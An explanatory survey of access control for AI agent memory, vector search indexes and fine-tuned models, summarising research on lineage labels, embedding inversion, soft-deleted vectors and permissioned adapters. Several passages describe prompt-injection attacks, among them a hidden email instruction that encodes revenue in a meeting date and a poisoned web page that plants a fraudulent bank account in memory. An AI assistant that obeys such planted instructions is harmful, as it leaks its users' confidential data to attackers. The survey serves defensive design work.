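Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, describe how the open-source software mem0 updates its memory during a conversation. Suppose Carol asks the assistant what staffing the June launch will cost, and it answers €160,000 a year. The software then does the following:

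1. It puts Carol's message and the reply into a prompt, together with a running summary of the whole conversation and the ten messages before them.
2. A language model extracts facts worth keeping, such as "Staffing the June launch adds €160,000 a year in pay".
3. For each fact, the software finds the ten stored memories with the most similar embeddings.
4. The model compares the fact with those memories and chooses an operation. It can add a new memory, update an existing one, delete one that the fact contradicts, or do nothing.
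5. The software stores the result with its embedding, so that a later search can return it to help answer a question or write another memory.

Under the join rule, each new memory would need a label at least as strict as every label on the conversation summary, the recent messages and the ten older memories. Overtaint would therefore build up quickly, with memories labeled more strictly than their content requires.

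Updating a memory entry can also cause problems. Suppose the memory already contains "The June launch needs two more engineers", which Bob may read. If the model adds "at €80,000 each" and the software raises the entry's label, Bob loses access to a fact he could already read. If the software doesn't raise the label, Bob sees the salary. Storing the addition as a separate entry avoids both outcomes.

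### What memory systems store with each entry

The best-known agent memory systems record little about who may read an entry. The table compares four of them, based on Chhikara and colleagues and on descriptions in *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance*, *ElephantBroker* (2026) and *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026).

| System | What it stores | Time and origin | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| mem0, graph version | People, places and other entities, with the relations between them | Creation time; no source link among the listed fields | No reader list or label among the listed fields |
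| MemGPT | Text that the model moves between its prompt and outside storage | No record of what produced a stored value | No tag or reader list |
| Zep | Raw messages, facts extracted from them, and summaries of related facts | Four timestamps per fact, for when it was true and when the system recorded it | Content tags, but no role-based reader list |
| A-MEM | Notes with keywords, tags and descriptions written by a model | Links to related notes, which need not be the note's inputs | Content tags, but no role-based reader list |

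Zep's timestamps could show that the starting salary was €80,000 until March, but not that only Alice and Carol may know the figure. A-MEM rewrites old notes when new information arrives, so it would need to recalculate their labels each time.

Some newer systems link facts to their origins. LiCoMemory, for example, keeps a link to the conversation turn, session or passage behind an entry, according to *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents*. But a link to Carol's question isn't enough, because the system also needs a record that the assistant opened the salary file to answer it.

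### The customer list that looks harmless

*Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* gives an example of what can go wrong when departments share a memory. A finance agent combines customers' incomes with their transactions to find "high-value customers". It stores a list of 12,400 customer numbers, with no names, incomes or sensitivity tag. A marketing agent later asks for high-value customers, and the memory returns the list.

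The marketing department has no permission to read the income column, but it now knows which customers finance selected partly by income. A filter that examines the stored list would not detect this. The database's access controls don't prevent it, because the marketing agent never queries the database.

### Checking every column behind a result

The paper proposes storing each result as an *Analytical Memory Unit* (AMU). An AMU contains the metric's name and value, the department that computed it, a time index and its lineage. The lineage lists each table the query used, the columns it read and the filters it applied. Income therefore appears in the record even if the query used it only to select customers, a case that Snowflake's lineage graph can miss.

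If a query read the column sets C₁ to Cₖ, and S is the company's list of sensitive columns, the software calculates the sensitive columns behind result a:

sensitive(a) = (C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ … ∪ Cₖ) ∩ S

It returns the result to department d only if d may read all of them:

sensitive(a) ⊆ permitted(d)

For the customer list, sensitive(a) includes income, which marketing may not read, so the memory skips that list and looks for an older one that marketing may read. If there is none, the marketing agent computes its own list from the columns it may use, perhaps from purchases alone. This can leave two different lists with the same name, so the software also compares how they were computed and flags the conflict.

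This check has the same effect as intersecting the reader sets, but the software runs it when someone asks for the result. It uses the department's permissions at that moment, so a department that loses access to income data also loses access to results based on it.

The paper proves that the check never returns a result derived from a sensitive column the department may not read. This holds because the software returns either a stored result that has passed the check or a new one computed only from columns the department may read. The proof assumes that the lineage is complete and that the new computation stays within the department's permissions.

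#### What the simulation measured

The main experiments are a Python simulation with no language model. Simulated finance, marketing and support departments request business metrics from a shared memory. The first experiments use a made-up database of five tables, and later ones use TPC-H, a standard database benchmark with eight tables.

| | Five tables | TPC-H |
|---|---|---|
| Leak rate without the column check | 18.8% | 25.5% |
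| Leak rate with the check and complete lineage | 0% | 0% |
| Leak rate with the check and half the columns recorded | 16.3% | 10.3% |
| Requests answered from memory without the check | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| Requests answered from memory with the check | 82.6% | 81.5% |

The zeros follow from the proof, as the paper acknowledges, so they aren't independent evidence that the method works. The simulation is more informative about the added load, roughly 13 extra database queries per 100 requests. The leak rates without the check depend on the chosen mix of requests and don't show how often real companies leak data this way.

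Incomplete lineage can remove most of the protection. With half the columns recorded in the lineage, the five-table database leaked almost as much as it did without any check. Leaks stopped once the lineage included 75% of the columns in the five-table database and 90% in TPC-H, whose sensitive columns are spread over more steps. The paper recommends at least 90%, but a company can't easily measure how much of its lineage is missing.

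Rather than rely on an agent's own account, the paper uses a program that reads the lineage from each database query. In a small test with a real agent and a mix of model-written and prepared queries, none of the nine requests produced a leak. However, the program can miss columns behind a database view or inside a stored procedure. The software treats a result as fully sensitive when extraction fails, so the paper argues that such gaps lead only to unnecessary blocking. But it also says that a view can hide a sensitive column without causing an error. The safeguard would not be triggered then, and the result could leak.

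The check also misses a risk score computed from income if the lineage lists only the score. And it examines one result at a time, so it can't stop someone from combining several permitted results to work out a forbidden one.

### Carrying labels over to text

The AMU suits database results, but a parser can't extract lineage from a sentence such as "Staffing the June launch adds €160,000 a year in pay". For text, the software has to record what the agent read.

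*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, a system for personal assistants that carries access restrictions over to derived text. Each sensitive record starts with an owner and a list of people who may receive it. When the assistant writes something from several records, FlowSeal registers the new text as a derived record and gives it the join of their labels, so a summary of two records needs authorisation for both before the assistant can send it to anyone else.

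Ordinary code intercepts every attempt to write or share something. It allows the attempt if the recipient is on a trusted list and blocks it if the recipient is on an untrusted list. For any other recipient, a separate language model compares the text with the protected records and returns only "safe" or "blocked". This model doesn't receive the conversation, so the person asking has fewer ways to manipulate its output.

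One attack in the paper reveals a secret without the assistant writing it, so checking the output for the secret isn't enough. For example, Bob could share a page with ten possible starting salaries and ask Carol's assistant to delete the wrong ones. The assistant never writes "€80,000", but that is the figure left on the page. This attack obtained 75.6% of the sensitive items against a defence that relied on detailed instructions to the assistant, and 2.3% against FlowSeal. No attack in the main tests obtained more than 3.3% against FlowSeal.

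FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, close to the 75.9% of the best alternative. But when the owner was willing to share, only 32.7% of the requested sensitive information reached the person who should have received it, compared with 61% to 86% for other defences, mainly because the assistant asked for consent less often with FlowSeal.

These results depend heavily on the separate model that checks the text. When Shim and colleagues replaced it with a rule that blocked every unknown recipient, the assistant completed none of the harmless tasks, though in that test all recipients were unknown and the owner ignored requests for consent. When they let everything through instead, the leak rate in one attack rose from 0.5% to 24.9%. FlowSeal calculates a strict label from the sources but lets a model override it based on the content, so a mistake by the model can expose a secret. Shim and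 colleagues say it sometimes misses paraphrases.

#### Labels that last from one request to the next

*SPA* still applies a result's stored label when the assistant reuses the result. After each request, *SPA* stores the result, its label and a short description separately. The model that plans the next task sees only the description.

Suppose Carol asks for the launch's staffing cost on Monday, and SPA stores "€160,000" as Confidential. On Tuesday she asks the assistant to post the cost in the engineering channel. The planner identifies the stored result from its description and writes a plan to retrieve and post it. Before running anything, the software works out each step's label and rejects the plan because the channel is only Internal. Asking another model to summarise the figure first wouldn't help, since the summary would have the same label.

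The paper tested this on AgentDojo and on a new version that divides each task into several requests. Both tests use prompt injections.

| | Single requests | Several requests |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks without label checks | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Successful attacks with label checks | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Tasks completed without label checks | 53.0% | 62.5% |
| Tasks completed with label checks | 29.0% | 35.3% |

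Almost no attacks succeeded even without label checks, because SPA fixes its plan before it reads any outside content. The tests therefore show little about how much security the labels add, but they show a large downside. Most of it comes from rules against using untrusted data in important actions, rather than from secrecy rules.

Labelled results were still reusable. When an earlier request had stored the result a later one needed, the later plan retrieved it 89.9% of the time with label checks and 95.4% without them. This is encouraging for agent memory, but a company would still need to test how often secrecy labels block useful work.

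### When a memory justifies an action

A record of where a memory came from can also protect against false or malicious content. Suppose the assistant reads a supplier's web page that contains a fraudulent bank account number and saves a summary. Weeks later, it retrieves the summary to pay an invoice. Without a record of its source, the number appears to come from the assistant's own notes.

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, address this with a digitally signed record for each memory. It identifies the writer, the time, the entries the memory came from, and a score from 0 to 1 for how strongly each one influenced it. It also contains a trust level from 0, for trusted content, to 3, for outside content. A new memory c takes the worst level among the parent entries p whose influence exceeds a threshold τ:

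trust(c) = max { trust(p) : influence(p, c) > τ }

If every link in a chain exceeds the threshold, the warning passes from the web page to the last memory in the chain, however many times the assistant has rewritten the text. The assistant can still read that memory and use it to answer questions, but can't use it to justify a sensitive action such as a payment unless the software replaces the account number with one from a trusted source.

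MemLineage's weak point is its influence threshold. In one simulated chain, the influence score starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% with each rewrite, reaching about 0.22 at the fifth link, where a threshold of 0.3 would lose the warning. If no parent exceeds the threshold, MemLineage treats the new memory as trusted. Ouyang and Hou call this conservative, but it is permissive, and they note that a company can reverse it. The safest setting gives every retrieved entry an influence of 1, which amounts to the join.

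Ouyang and Hou's main test uses scripted attacks without a live model. Signatures alone stopped one of three attack types, while the full MemLineage system stopped all three. In a smaller test, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex summarised an outside document in one session and used the summary in the next. The model took the forbidden action in 5 of 20 trials without protection and in none with MemLineage. With so few trials, the true rate with MemLineage could still be as high as 16%.

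MemLineage leaves secrecy out of its scope. A company could also use the paper's record of parent entries to calculate who may read a memory, but it should then count every parent, even those with little influence on the memory.

### Memory shared by people with different rights

According to the 2026 survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, systems with several agents usually either share all their memory or give each agent its own. Sharing everything exposes private information, while separate memories prevent agents from learning from each other's work. The survey overlooks at least one earlier design when it calls access control lists for natural-language memories "unexplored".

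Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Memory*, propose a private memory for each user and a shared one. Each entry permanently records who contributed it, when, which agents helped write it and which resources they used. The system also keeps two lists that can change over time, one of the agents each person may use and one of the resources each agent may use. When agent a answers user u at time t, it may draw on a memory m only if:

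agents(m) ⊆ agents(u, t) and resources(m) ⊆ resources(a, t)

An answering agent can retrieve a memory only if it has access to every resource used to create that memory and the user currently has access to every agent that helped write it. If Bob uses an engineering agent that can't open the salary file, the agent can't retrieve the €160,000 entry for him. For this check to work on a memory made from other memories, its resource list must also include every resource used to create those older memories.

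The rule checks Bob's access to agents but not his access to files. Suppose Bob and Carol may both use a planning agent that can open the salary file. The rule would then let that agent give Bob the €160,000 entry, even though he isn't on the file's access list. A company whose permissions differ from person to person would need a third condition, that the user may read every source the memory was derived from.

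*Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* points out another gap in Collaborative Memory, which treats each entry as a unit and doesn't track individual database columns. If the marketing agent may use the customer database but not its income column, the rule could still let it retrieve the list of high-value customers.

Rezazadeh and colleagues also let the system remove names or sensitive details before it shares a memory. *AIM* (2026) goes further by automatically classifying each memory as private or shared and enforcing that classification in the search index. Two categories are probably too few for the running example, because Alice and Carol may share the pay entry with each other but not with Bob.

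No method tested on the *GateMem* (2026) benchmark achieved robust access control without becoming less useful, according to *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance*. The benchmark has 91 long conversations among several people and 2,218 hidden checks of whether an agent gives useful answers, respects access limits and forgets what someone has asked it to delete.

A low leak rate in a test is also weak evidence that a shared memory is safe. *Who Remembers What?* (2026), which tests shared memory with made-up users, warns that low leakage in its own tests doesn't justify using such a memory without access control and a privacy review. A test that searched the assistant's answers for "€80,000" would miss the €160,000 entry, even though Bob can work out the salary from it.

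## Embeddings and vector indexes

An attacker can often reconstruct much of a text from its embedding, so the embedding needs the same sensitivity label and read permissions as the text. A company might protect the embedding less carefully than the original file because a list of numbers looks harmless.

### Recovering text from an embedding

*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov et al., 2023) describes Vec2Text, the best-known method for recovering text from embeddings. A trained model guesses the text, the software embeds the guess, and a second model revises the guess to bring its embedding closer to the target. With 50 rounds of revision, Vec2Text recovered 92% of 32-token passages word for word. From embeddings of hospital notes that contained made-up names, it recovered 89% of the full names.

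The 92% applies to an open embedding model and passages similar to the training data. With an OpenAI model, Vec2Text exactly recovered 61% of 32-token passages but only 8% of passages averaging 81 tokens, although it still got most of the words right in the longer ones.

Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated these experiments in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*. They confirmed the main results but often got lower scores on texts unlike the training data. They also tested whether passwords could be recovered, since passwords have little meaning for an embedding to capture. They recovered 36% of easy passwords, such as "josue12", and 4% of hard ones from OpenAI embeddings.

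In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tested newer commercial models on texts of 60 to 80 characters, with at most five rounds of revision. They exactly recovered 47% of health-related instructions and about a quarter of general ones from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, and 32% and 18.5% from Mistral's model. Carol's summary is about as short, at 57 characters. But Elaasar and Lopes didn't measure how often numbers were recovered correctly, so it isn't clear how often an attacker would get €80,000 rather than some other figure.

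### What makes recovery harder

A longer text is harder to recover from its embedding because the embedding has the same number of values whatever the text's length. A chunk with several paragraphs of the salary file is therefore safer than the one-line summary or memory entry. AI-written notes are often short, so their embeddings may reveal more than those of the original documents.

An attacker using Vec2Text also has to be able to query the embedding model and needs a large set of texts with their embeddings. Neither is much of an obstacle with a commercial model. At 2023 prices, embedding five million passages cost $35. Newer methods need less. *ALGEN* (2025) describes a method that works with only a few leaked samples. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) describes one that doesn't require training a separate model for each embedding model, but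 still has to query the one that produced the embedding.

Keeping the choice of embedding model secret may not protect the embeddings. In *Embedding Inference Attack*, Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026) identify the model from the documents a search system returns, as long as the documents are public and the model is on a list of candidates. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to translate embeddings from an unknown model into those of a known one, without identifying the unknown model or having any text embedded by both. This is possible because different models arrange meanings in similar patterns.

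Jha and colleagues tested this on 50 emails from Enron, a defunct energy company. For some pairs of models, GPT-4o judged that the reconstructions revealed information about as many as 80% of the emails. This standard is much easier to meet than exact recovery, since a name or a topic could be enough. The method also needs many embeddings from the unknown model, so someone could use it on a large stolen database but not on a single leaked embedding. The translation worked almost as well with 50,000 embeddings as with a million, but it was poor with 10,000.

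Another defence is to add a little random noise to each embedding. Morris and colleagues found that this cut Vec2Text's reconstruction score to 13% of its original value, while search quality fell by only 2%. But noise gives much less protection against an attacker who expects it. In *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a model to remove some of the noise before reconstructing the text. With the same amount of noise, they reached 78% of the noise-free score for one embedding model and 72% for another.

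### Searching an index with restricted chunks

Bob needs none of these methods if the search engine gives him the text of a salary chunk. The engine has to apply his permissions to prevent that, and how much work that takes depends on how it searches.

Many vector databases use an index called *HNSW* (Hierarchical Navigable Small World), a graph in which each embedding is a point linked to some of its nearest neighbours. A search starts at one point and keeps moving to the neighbour closest to the query until no neighbour is closer. Upper layers with fewer points let the search cover long distances quickly. The search is fast but can miss some of the embeddings closest to the query. The share of the closest embeddings it finds is called its *recall*.

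Suppose Bob asks what the June launch will cost, and the software requests the five closest chunks. Four come from the salary file and one from the roadmap.

If the software filters *after* the search, it removes the four salary chunks and leaves only one result, even if other useful roadmap chunks were only slightly further away. It can request more chunks, but the search then takes longer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes this method as insufficient on its own. The database has already returned the restricted text, so a single faulty filter can pass it to the model.

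If the database filters *before or during* the search, it selects only from chunks whose stored reader list includes Bob, so it can fill all five places with roadmap chunks. But the path to a roadmap chunk may run through salary chunks. If the search avoids the salary chunks, it may never reach some of the chunks Bob is allowed to read. If it passes through them, it takes time to examine chunks it can't return. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) describes both wasted effort and lower recall when everyone shares one index. Comparing the query with every permitted chunk misses nothing but is slow for a large collection.

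The company could also build a *separate index* for each group. Bob's searches would then be fast and couldn't reach a salary chunk, but every group allowed to read the roadmap would need its own copy of the roadmap's chunks. To avoid the copies, the company could build one index for each reader set. To answer Carol's question, the software would then have to search the {Alice, Carol} and {Alice, Bob, Carol} indexes and merge the results. The number of indexes could also grow quickly, since n people can form 2ⁿ − 1 reader sets, or 1,023 for ten people.

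*Don't Stir the Pot!* proposes a compromise that groups chunks by who may read them, then copies or merges groups within a storage limit. The method first searches the groups in which the user may read every chunk, then uses the distances of those results to determine how much of the mixed groups it can skip.

The survey *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) concludes that late permission checks are much riskier than early ones. It cites an experiment in which checks inside the database reduced leaks between customers from 0.2% to zero across 1,000 queries. The difference seems to be only two queries, so the stronger argument for early checks is that text the database never releases can't leak later. The survey reports that some defences remained vulnerable when 5% to 10% of the documents' labels were wrong.

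*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives an example that combines the methods by filtering during the search, checking the results again afterwards, and putting the most restricted material in a separate index. The salary file would be a good candidate for that index.

### When the copied permissions are out of date

These methods usually rely on permissions that the software copied when it indexed the files. Suppose the company indexed the salary file in January, when Bob was helping with hiring and could read it. Alice removes his access in March, but the salary chunks still list him as a reader, so a filter during the search lets them through and the assistant tells him the starting pay.

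A filter that runs after the search has the same problem if it uses the stored list. Checking each result with the system that holds the original file would catch the change but add a delay. With separate indexes, someone has to move the salary chunks out of every index that Bob can search.

Azure AI Search picks up a change to a file's permissions only when it next synchronises with the source, and sometimes not even then. The service can copy permissions from SharePoint, Microsoft's platform for storing and sharing files. According to Microsoft, how soon Bob loses access depends on what Alice changes:

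| What Alice changes | When Bob stops seeing the salary chunks |
|---|---|
| The salary file's own reader list | After the next successful run of the indexer, the program that updates the index |
| The reader list of the folder, which the file inherits | After an administrator resyncs permissions or someone edits the file |
| The members of a group on the list | Usually at his next search, because Azure looks up his groups when he searches |

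The folder case is probably common, because SharePoint files inherit their folder's permissions unless someone sets different ones. The first row applies only to a preview version from May 2026. Earlier versions copied an item's permissions once and didn't update the copy when those permissions changed.

Amazon's Bedrock service also copies group memberships, according to AWS's *Document-level access controls*. So removing Bob from a group would presumably have no effect until Bedrock next collected the data.

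If Azure can't check someone's permissions, it returns an error and no results. But two preview versions from 2025 returned every document if an application didn't pass on the user's identity. Microsoft changed this in November 2025. For companies that need SharePoint's full permission rules, Microsoft recommends querying SharePoint directly, which avoids the copied lists.

None of these updates corrects derivatives such as Carol's summary, which has its own reader list.

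### Why deleted embeddings stay in the index

When Alice deletes the salary file, the database should delete its embeddings too. But in an HNSW index, searches for other chunks may pass through those embeddings, so removing one without repairing the links around it could make some of its neighbours hard or impossible to reach.

Most HNSW indexes therefore use *soft deletion*. The software marks a point as deleted and leaves it out of search results, but keeps its embedding and links in storage. *Curator* (2024) explains that the index may later overwrite the old embedding with a new one. Until then, according to *VectorMaton* (2026), deleted entries take up space and may slow searches as they accumulate.

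*How Should We Evaluate Data Deletion in Graph-Based ANN Indexes?* (2025) compares this approach with physically removing the point and with rebuilding the index from the remaining data. Physical removal requires new links among the point's former neighbours. *Graph-based Nearest Neighbors with Dynamic Updates via Random Walks* (2025) considers linking every neighbour to every other, which keeps searches equivalent to those before the deletion. But deleting a point with 32 neighbours could add up to 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 links. Adding fewer links takes less work, but the software still has to calculate many distances to choose them.

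### What Ghost Vectors recovered

*Ghost Vectors* (Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues, June 2026) examines what an attacker could recover from soft-deleted embeddings. The attacker can read the database's raw files, for example as an administrator or from a stolen backup. Bob couldn't read those files through the search box.

They loaded 5,000 Wikipedia texts into each of three systems and treated 500 as deleted:

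- **ChromaDB** no longer returned the deleted records, but all 500 embeddings were still in its index file, essentially unchanged.
- **FAISS** has no delete function for the type of index they tested, so every embedding stayed.
- **Weaviate** used slightly more disk space after the deletion. They couldn't read its storage format, so they only inferred that the embeddings were still there.

They then ran Vec2Text on the embeddings from ChromaDB and FAISS. The ChromaDB reconstructions scored 0.207 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the word sequence matches the original, with 1 for a perfect match. That is low, and even embeddings to which they had added heavy noise scored about 0.07, because fluent text shares some words with almost any other text. But a poor reconstruction can still contain a name, and in a set of 98 biographies of living people, the reconstructions recovered 25.5% of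 personal names and 46.4% of locations.

The researchers recovered half of the patients' surnames and 28% of the diagnoses from 1,000 made-up medical records, but no dates of birth or record numbers. On real intensive-care notes, the score was close to zero. It rose to 0.232 after they trained the model on medical text and used a more thorough search, but they reported that score only for the records they retained.

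Chakraborttii and colleagues also argue that an attacker doesn't need to know which embedding model the company used, but their evidence is weak. They used other models to check that the reconstructions resembled the originals, which doesn't show that they could invert those models' embeddings. When they tried OpenAI embeddings, the score was only 0.02.

### Destroying the key

Their remedy, *epoch key rotation*, encrypts a user's deleted embeddings and then destroys the key. The encrypted embeddings stay in the index but are useless without the key. Encrypting 500 embeddings took 2.5 milliseconds, compared with over two seconds to rebuild the index. Vec2Text recovered none of the personal information after encryption.

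The comparison with rebuilding is unfair. Chakraborttii and colleagues count rebuilding as a failure because an attacker may have copied the index beforehand, but key rotation has the same weakness. It encrypts the embeddings only at deletion, and they concede that earlier copies remain readable. For example, destroying a key in April doesn't protect the salary embeddings in a backup from February.

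The company also has to make sure the key can't be recovered. Deleting it from an ordinary SQLite database can leave it on disk, so Chakraborttii and colleagues recommend separate, preferably hardware-protected, key storage. The system also produces a signed record of each rotation, which an auditor could use to check when the company reported the rotation, but the record can't prove that no copy of the key or the embeddings survives.

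Encryption doesn't repair the graph either. The encrypted points remain in it, so the company would still need to remove them and relink their neighbours from time to time. In one test, the search found 90.4% of the ten closest results with encryption, compared with 100% under soft deletion.

The design gives each user a key, which suits records about one person. The embedding of Carol's summary depends on two files, so a key for either file alone wouldn't be enough. The company would need keys based on the summary's lineage.

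## Who may use a model fine-tuned on restricted data

A fine-tuned model can't store a reader list with each fact it has learned, as a vector index can with each chunk. If the company trains a model on the salary file and the roadmap and then gives it to all staff, the only permission left to check is permission to use the model itself, which Bob has.

### How much a fine-tuned model gives away

Researchers often test for leaks by giving a model the start of a training text and checking whether it supplies the rest. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025), for example, tests models trained on Enron emails by prompting them with the part of an email just before a phone number. An attack succeeded only if the model produced exactly the right digits. In the running example, Bob could type "An engineer starts at €" and see whether the model continues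 with "80,000".

*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) describes repetition in the training data as one of the strongest factors in the risk that a model will reveal a text, so a starting salary that appears in twenty offer letters is at more risk than one that appears in a single file. A secret missing from the model's most likely answer may still appear if someone asks for many different answers.

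A leak rate measured on one model doesn't transfer well to another. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models revealed more personal data even without fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning didn't consistently increase the amount in models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The rate also varied between seven languages within the same training run. An average rate can also hide a high risk to particular people. *TRAP* (2026) cites an audit of medical imaging models in which an attacker could tell almost perfectly whether certain patients were in the training data, although the attack barely beat chance overall.

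In *Permissioned LLMs*, Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly a fine-tuned model's behaviour reflects its training data. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on different subject areas. On a set of short factual questions, the share of exactly correct answers was about 50 percentage points higher when the model had trained on the subject of the questions than when it had trained on another subject.

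They also tried *membership inference*, in which someone who already has a text tries to tell whether the model trained on it. The simplest version measures only how well the model predicts the text. On four of the five datasets it scored between 0.97 and 1.00, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These scores somewhat overstate how well the attack works, because the texts the model hadn't seen came from other subject areas. On the fifth dataset, where the areas were very similar, it scored 0.81 for Llama and 0.95 for Mistral.

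Removing names and addresses before training helps, but *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that a fine-tuned model may still leak. This step would not protect the salary file, which contains a pay figure and no names.

### The all-documents rule

In their position paper, Bhatt and colleagues propose that a company may give someone a fine-tuned model only if that person is authorised to read every document in its training set. This applies the intersection of reader sets, described earlier, to model weights. Under this rule, Alice and Carol may use a model trained on both files, but Bob may not.

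The rule doesn't depend on how much the model memorises. Even if it reproduced its whole training set, Alice and Carol would see only data they could already open. Bhatt and colleagues assume that the company starts from a publicly available model, so only the fine-tuning data matters.

Like the join, the rule doesn't account for files that are sensitive only in combination, such as the budget sheet and the welcome note. It also relies on correct reader lists. If someone has wrongly listed Bob as a reader of Carol's summary, he could get the €80,000 figure from a model trained on it. Bhatt and colleagues say companies need to detect such mistakes, and they leave changing permissions to future work.

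### Choosing the documents and the users

If only people with access to all of a model's training data may use it, a company that trains on all its private files might have no employee who qualifies. Under the same rule, a model for the whole company could be trained only on documents that everyone may read, which would probably leave out much of what would make it useful. Training a separate model for each person would avoid both problems but cost far too much.

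Bhatt and colleagues model this as a graph that connects each reader (a person or a group) to the documents they may open. A *biclique* is a set of documents and a set of readers in which every reader is connected to every document. The readers in any biclique can therefore safely use a model fine-tuned on its documents.

The running example has two bicliques that can't be made any larger:

| Training set | Who may use the model | Connections |
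|---|---|---|
| Salary file and roadmap | Alice, Carol | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Roadmap | Alice, Bob, Carol | 1 × 3 = 3 |

Training on both files has more connections than training on the roadmap alone, so a method that maximises connections would choose both files and leave Bob without a model. If ten more engineers could read the roadmap, training on it alone would have 13 connections, far more than training on both files, and the method would choose that instead. Alice and Carol would then have a model with no information about pay.

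This is a trade-off between covering more documents and covering more users. Counting connections is a crude way to make this trade-off, because it gives a lunch menu the same weight as the product roadmap. Bhatt and colleagues suggest, as a later improvement, giving more weight to important documents or users.

If an administrator already knows who should use the model, the software only has to go through the files once and keep those that everyone in the group may read. If the administrator has no preference, finding the biclique with the most connections is *NP-complete*, which means that no known method solves it quickly for every graph. Bhatt and colleagues therefore use a shortcut:

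1. Take each distinct reader list in the company as a possible group of users.
2. Collect every document that the whole group may read.
3. Add anyone else who may read all of those documents.
4. Keep the combination with the most connections.

The shortcut can miss the best answer, but it never picks an unsafe one. It should work fairly well in companies where a few reader lists cover most files. Bhatt and colleagues report that Microsoft offers an initial version of their solution in Copilot Tuning, which lets large organisations fine-tune models on their own data.

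### Checking everyone in the conversation

The same paper has a similar rule for retrieval. Before the software puts a document into the prompt, it should check that everyone involved in the interaction may read it. For an email, that includes every recipient, and for a shared document, everyone who can open it.

Bhatt and colleagues give an example of a leak that even a careful user would miss. Bob emails Alice to suggest a meeting and hides an instruction in the message for her assistant to look up a project's revenue in millions and propose that day of the month. When Alice asks for a reply, the assistant finds that the revenue is $7 million and drafts "how about 7th May?" Alice sees nothing wrong with the draft and sends it.

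A filter that looks for revenue figures would miss this too. The rule keeps the revenue document out of the prompt because Bob isn't allowed to read it. If Alice is reviewing the draft, the assistant can ask for her consent to use the document, but if it sends emails without review, it must leave the document out.

When the assistant uses a fine-tuned model, everyone involved must be authorised to access all of that model's training data. If one of them works for another company, there may be no fine-tuned model that meets this requirement, and the assistant then has to use a general public model.

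This could make an assistant much less helpful for writing to people outside the company, since they have access to almost nothing in its files. Alice would have to approve many harmless documents, and people who get too many consent requests tend to stop reading them.

### A separate adapter for each set of readers

The all-documents rule seems to need a whole model for each group of users. *Adapters* make this cheaper. An adapter is a small set of added weights that holds the result of fine-tuning and that software can attach or remove. The most common type, *LoRA*, leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

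new weights = W + BA

Training changes only A and B. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, they together contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many.

Jayaraman and colleagues, most of them at Oracle, divide a company's data into *security domains*, each containing records with identical access requirements, and train an adapter for each domain. When someone asks a question, software outside the model checks who they are and attaches only the adapters they are entitled to use. If Bob may see the roadmap but not salaries, the software attaches only the roadmap adapter, so no wording of his question can make the model use the salary adapter.

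The formal condition is that an answer to user u may depend only on the shared base model and these weights:

W(u) = the union of W(s) for every domain s that u may read

This is the same kind of guarantee as the all-documents rule, because the base model plus Bob's adapters is in effect a model fine-tuned only on files he may read. The proof assumes nobody can fake credentials.

Carol may read both domains, which raises the question of how to combine them. Jayaraman and colleagues tried three ways:

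- **Activate** attaches both adapters and averages their effects while the model runs.
- **Merge** combines the two adapters into one beforehand.
- **Union** trains a new adapter on the data from both domains.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B when a user had access to two domains. Each number is the gap, in percentage points, between exact-answer accuracy with the right adapters and with adapters for other domains. A small gap mostly means that combining the adapters damaged what the model had learned.

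| Dataset | Activate | Merge | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous science (WMDP) | 27 | 21 | 34 |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA) | 9 | 5 | 31 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 20 | 18 | 59 |
| News articles (RCV1) | 3 | 4 | 24 |

Union was clearly the best, and it kept its advantage with more than four domains, while Activate became close to useless beyond two. But Union needs an adapter for every combination of domains that some employee can access. The number of adapters can grow quickly, as with a separate search index for each reader set, although Jayaraman and colleagues expect real companies to need far fewer than the maximum. If Bob later joins a project that gives him a combination with no adapter, someone has to train one before he can use that combination.

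Audits by Jayaraman and colleagues show that the adapters behave differently from one another. The audits can't prove that restricted text never gets out, so that assurance has to come from leaving the adapter unattached. The researchers also tested access rules written into the prompt and found them ineffective.

*AC-LoRA* (Lazier, Dhar and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to avoid training all the combinations. The system keeps one adapter per restricted dataset, along with embeddings of that dataset's documents. For each question, it finds the adapters the user is permitted to use whose documents are most similar to the question, runs them, and merges their outputs according to the similarity scores. In tests on two datasets, it matched or beat the best existing methods for mixing adapters.

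According to Huawei, which developed AC-LoRA, the system tells users when the most relevant information may be in an adapter they can't access. This weakens the isolation slightly. If Bob asks whether the company is planning layoffs in his team and gets that message, he learns that there may be restricted information about it. A company could switch the message off, but then Bob wouldn't know that his answer might be incomplete.

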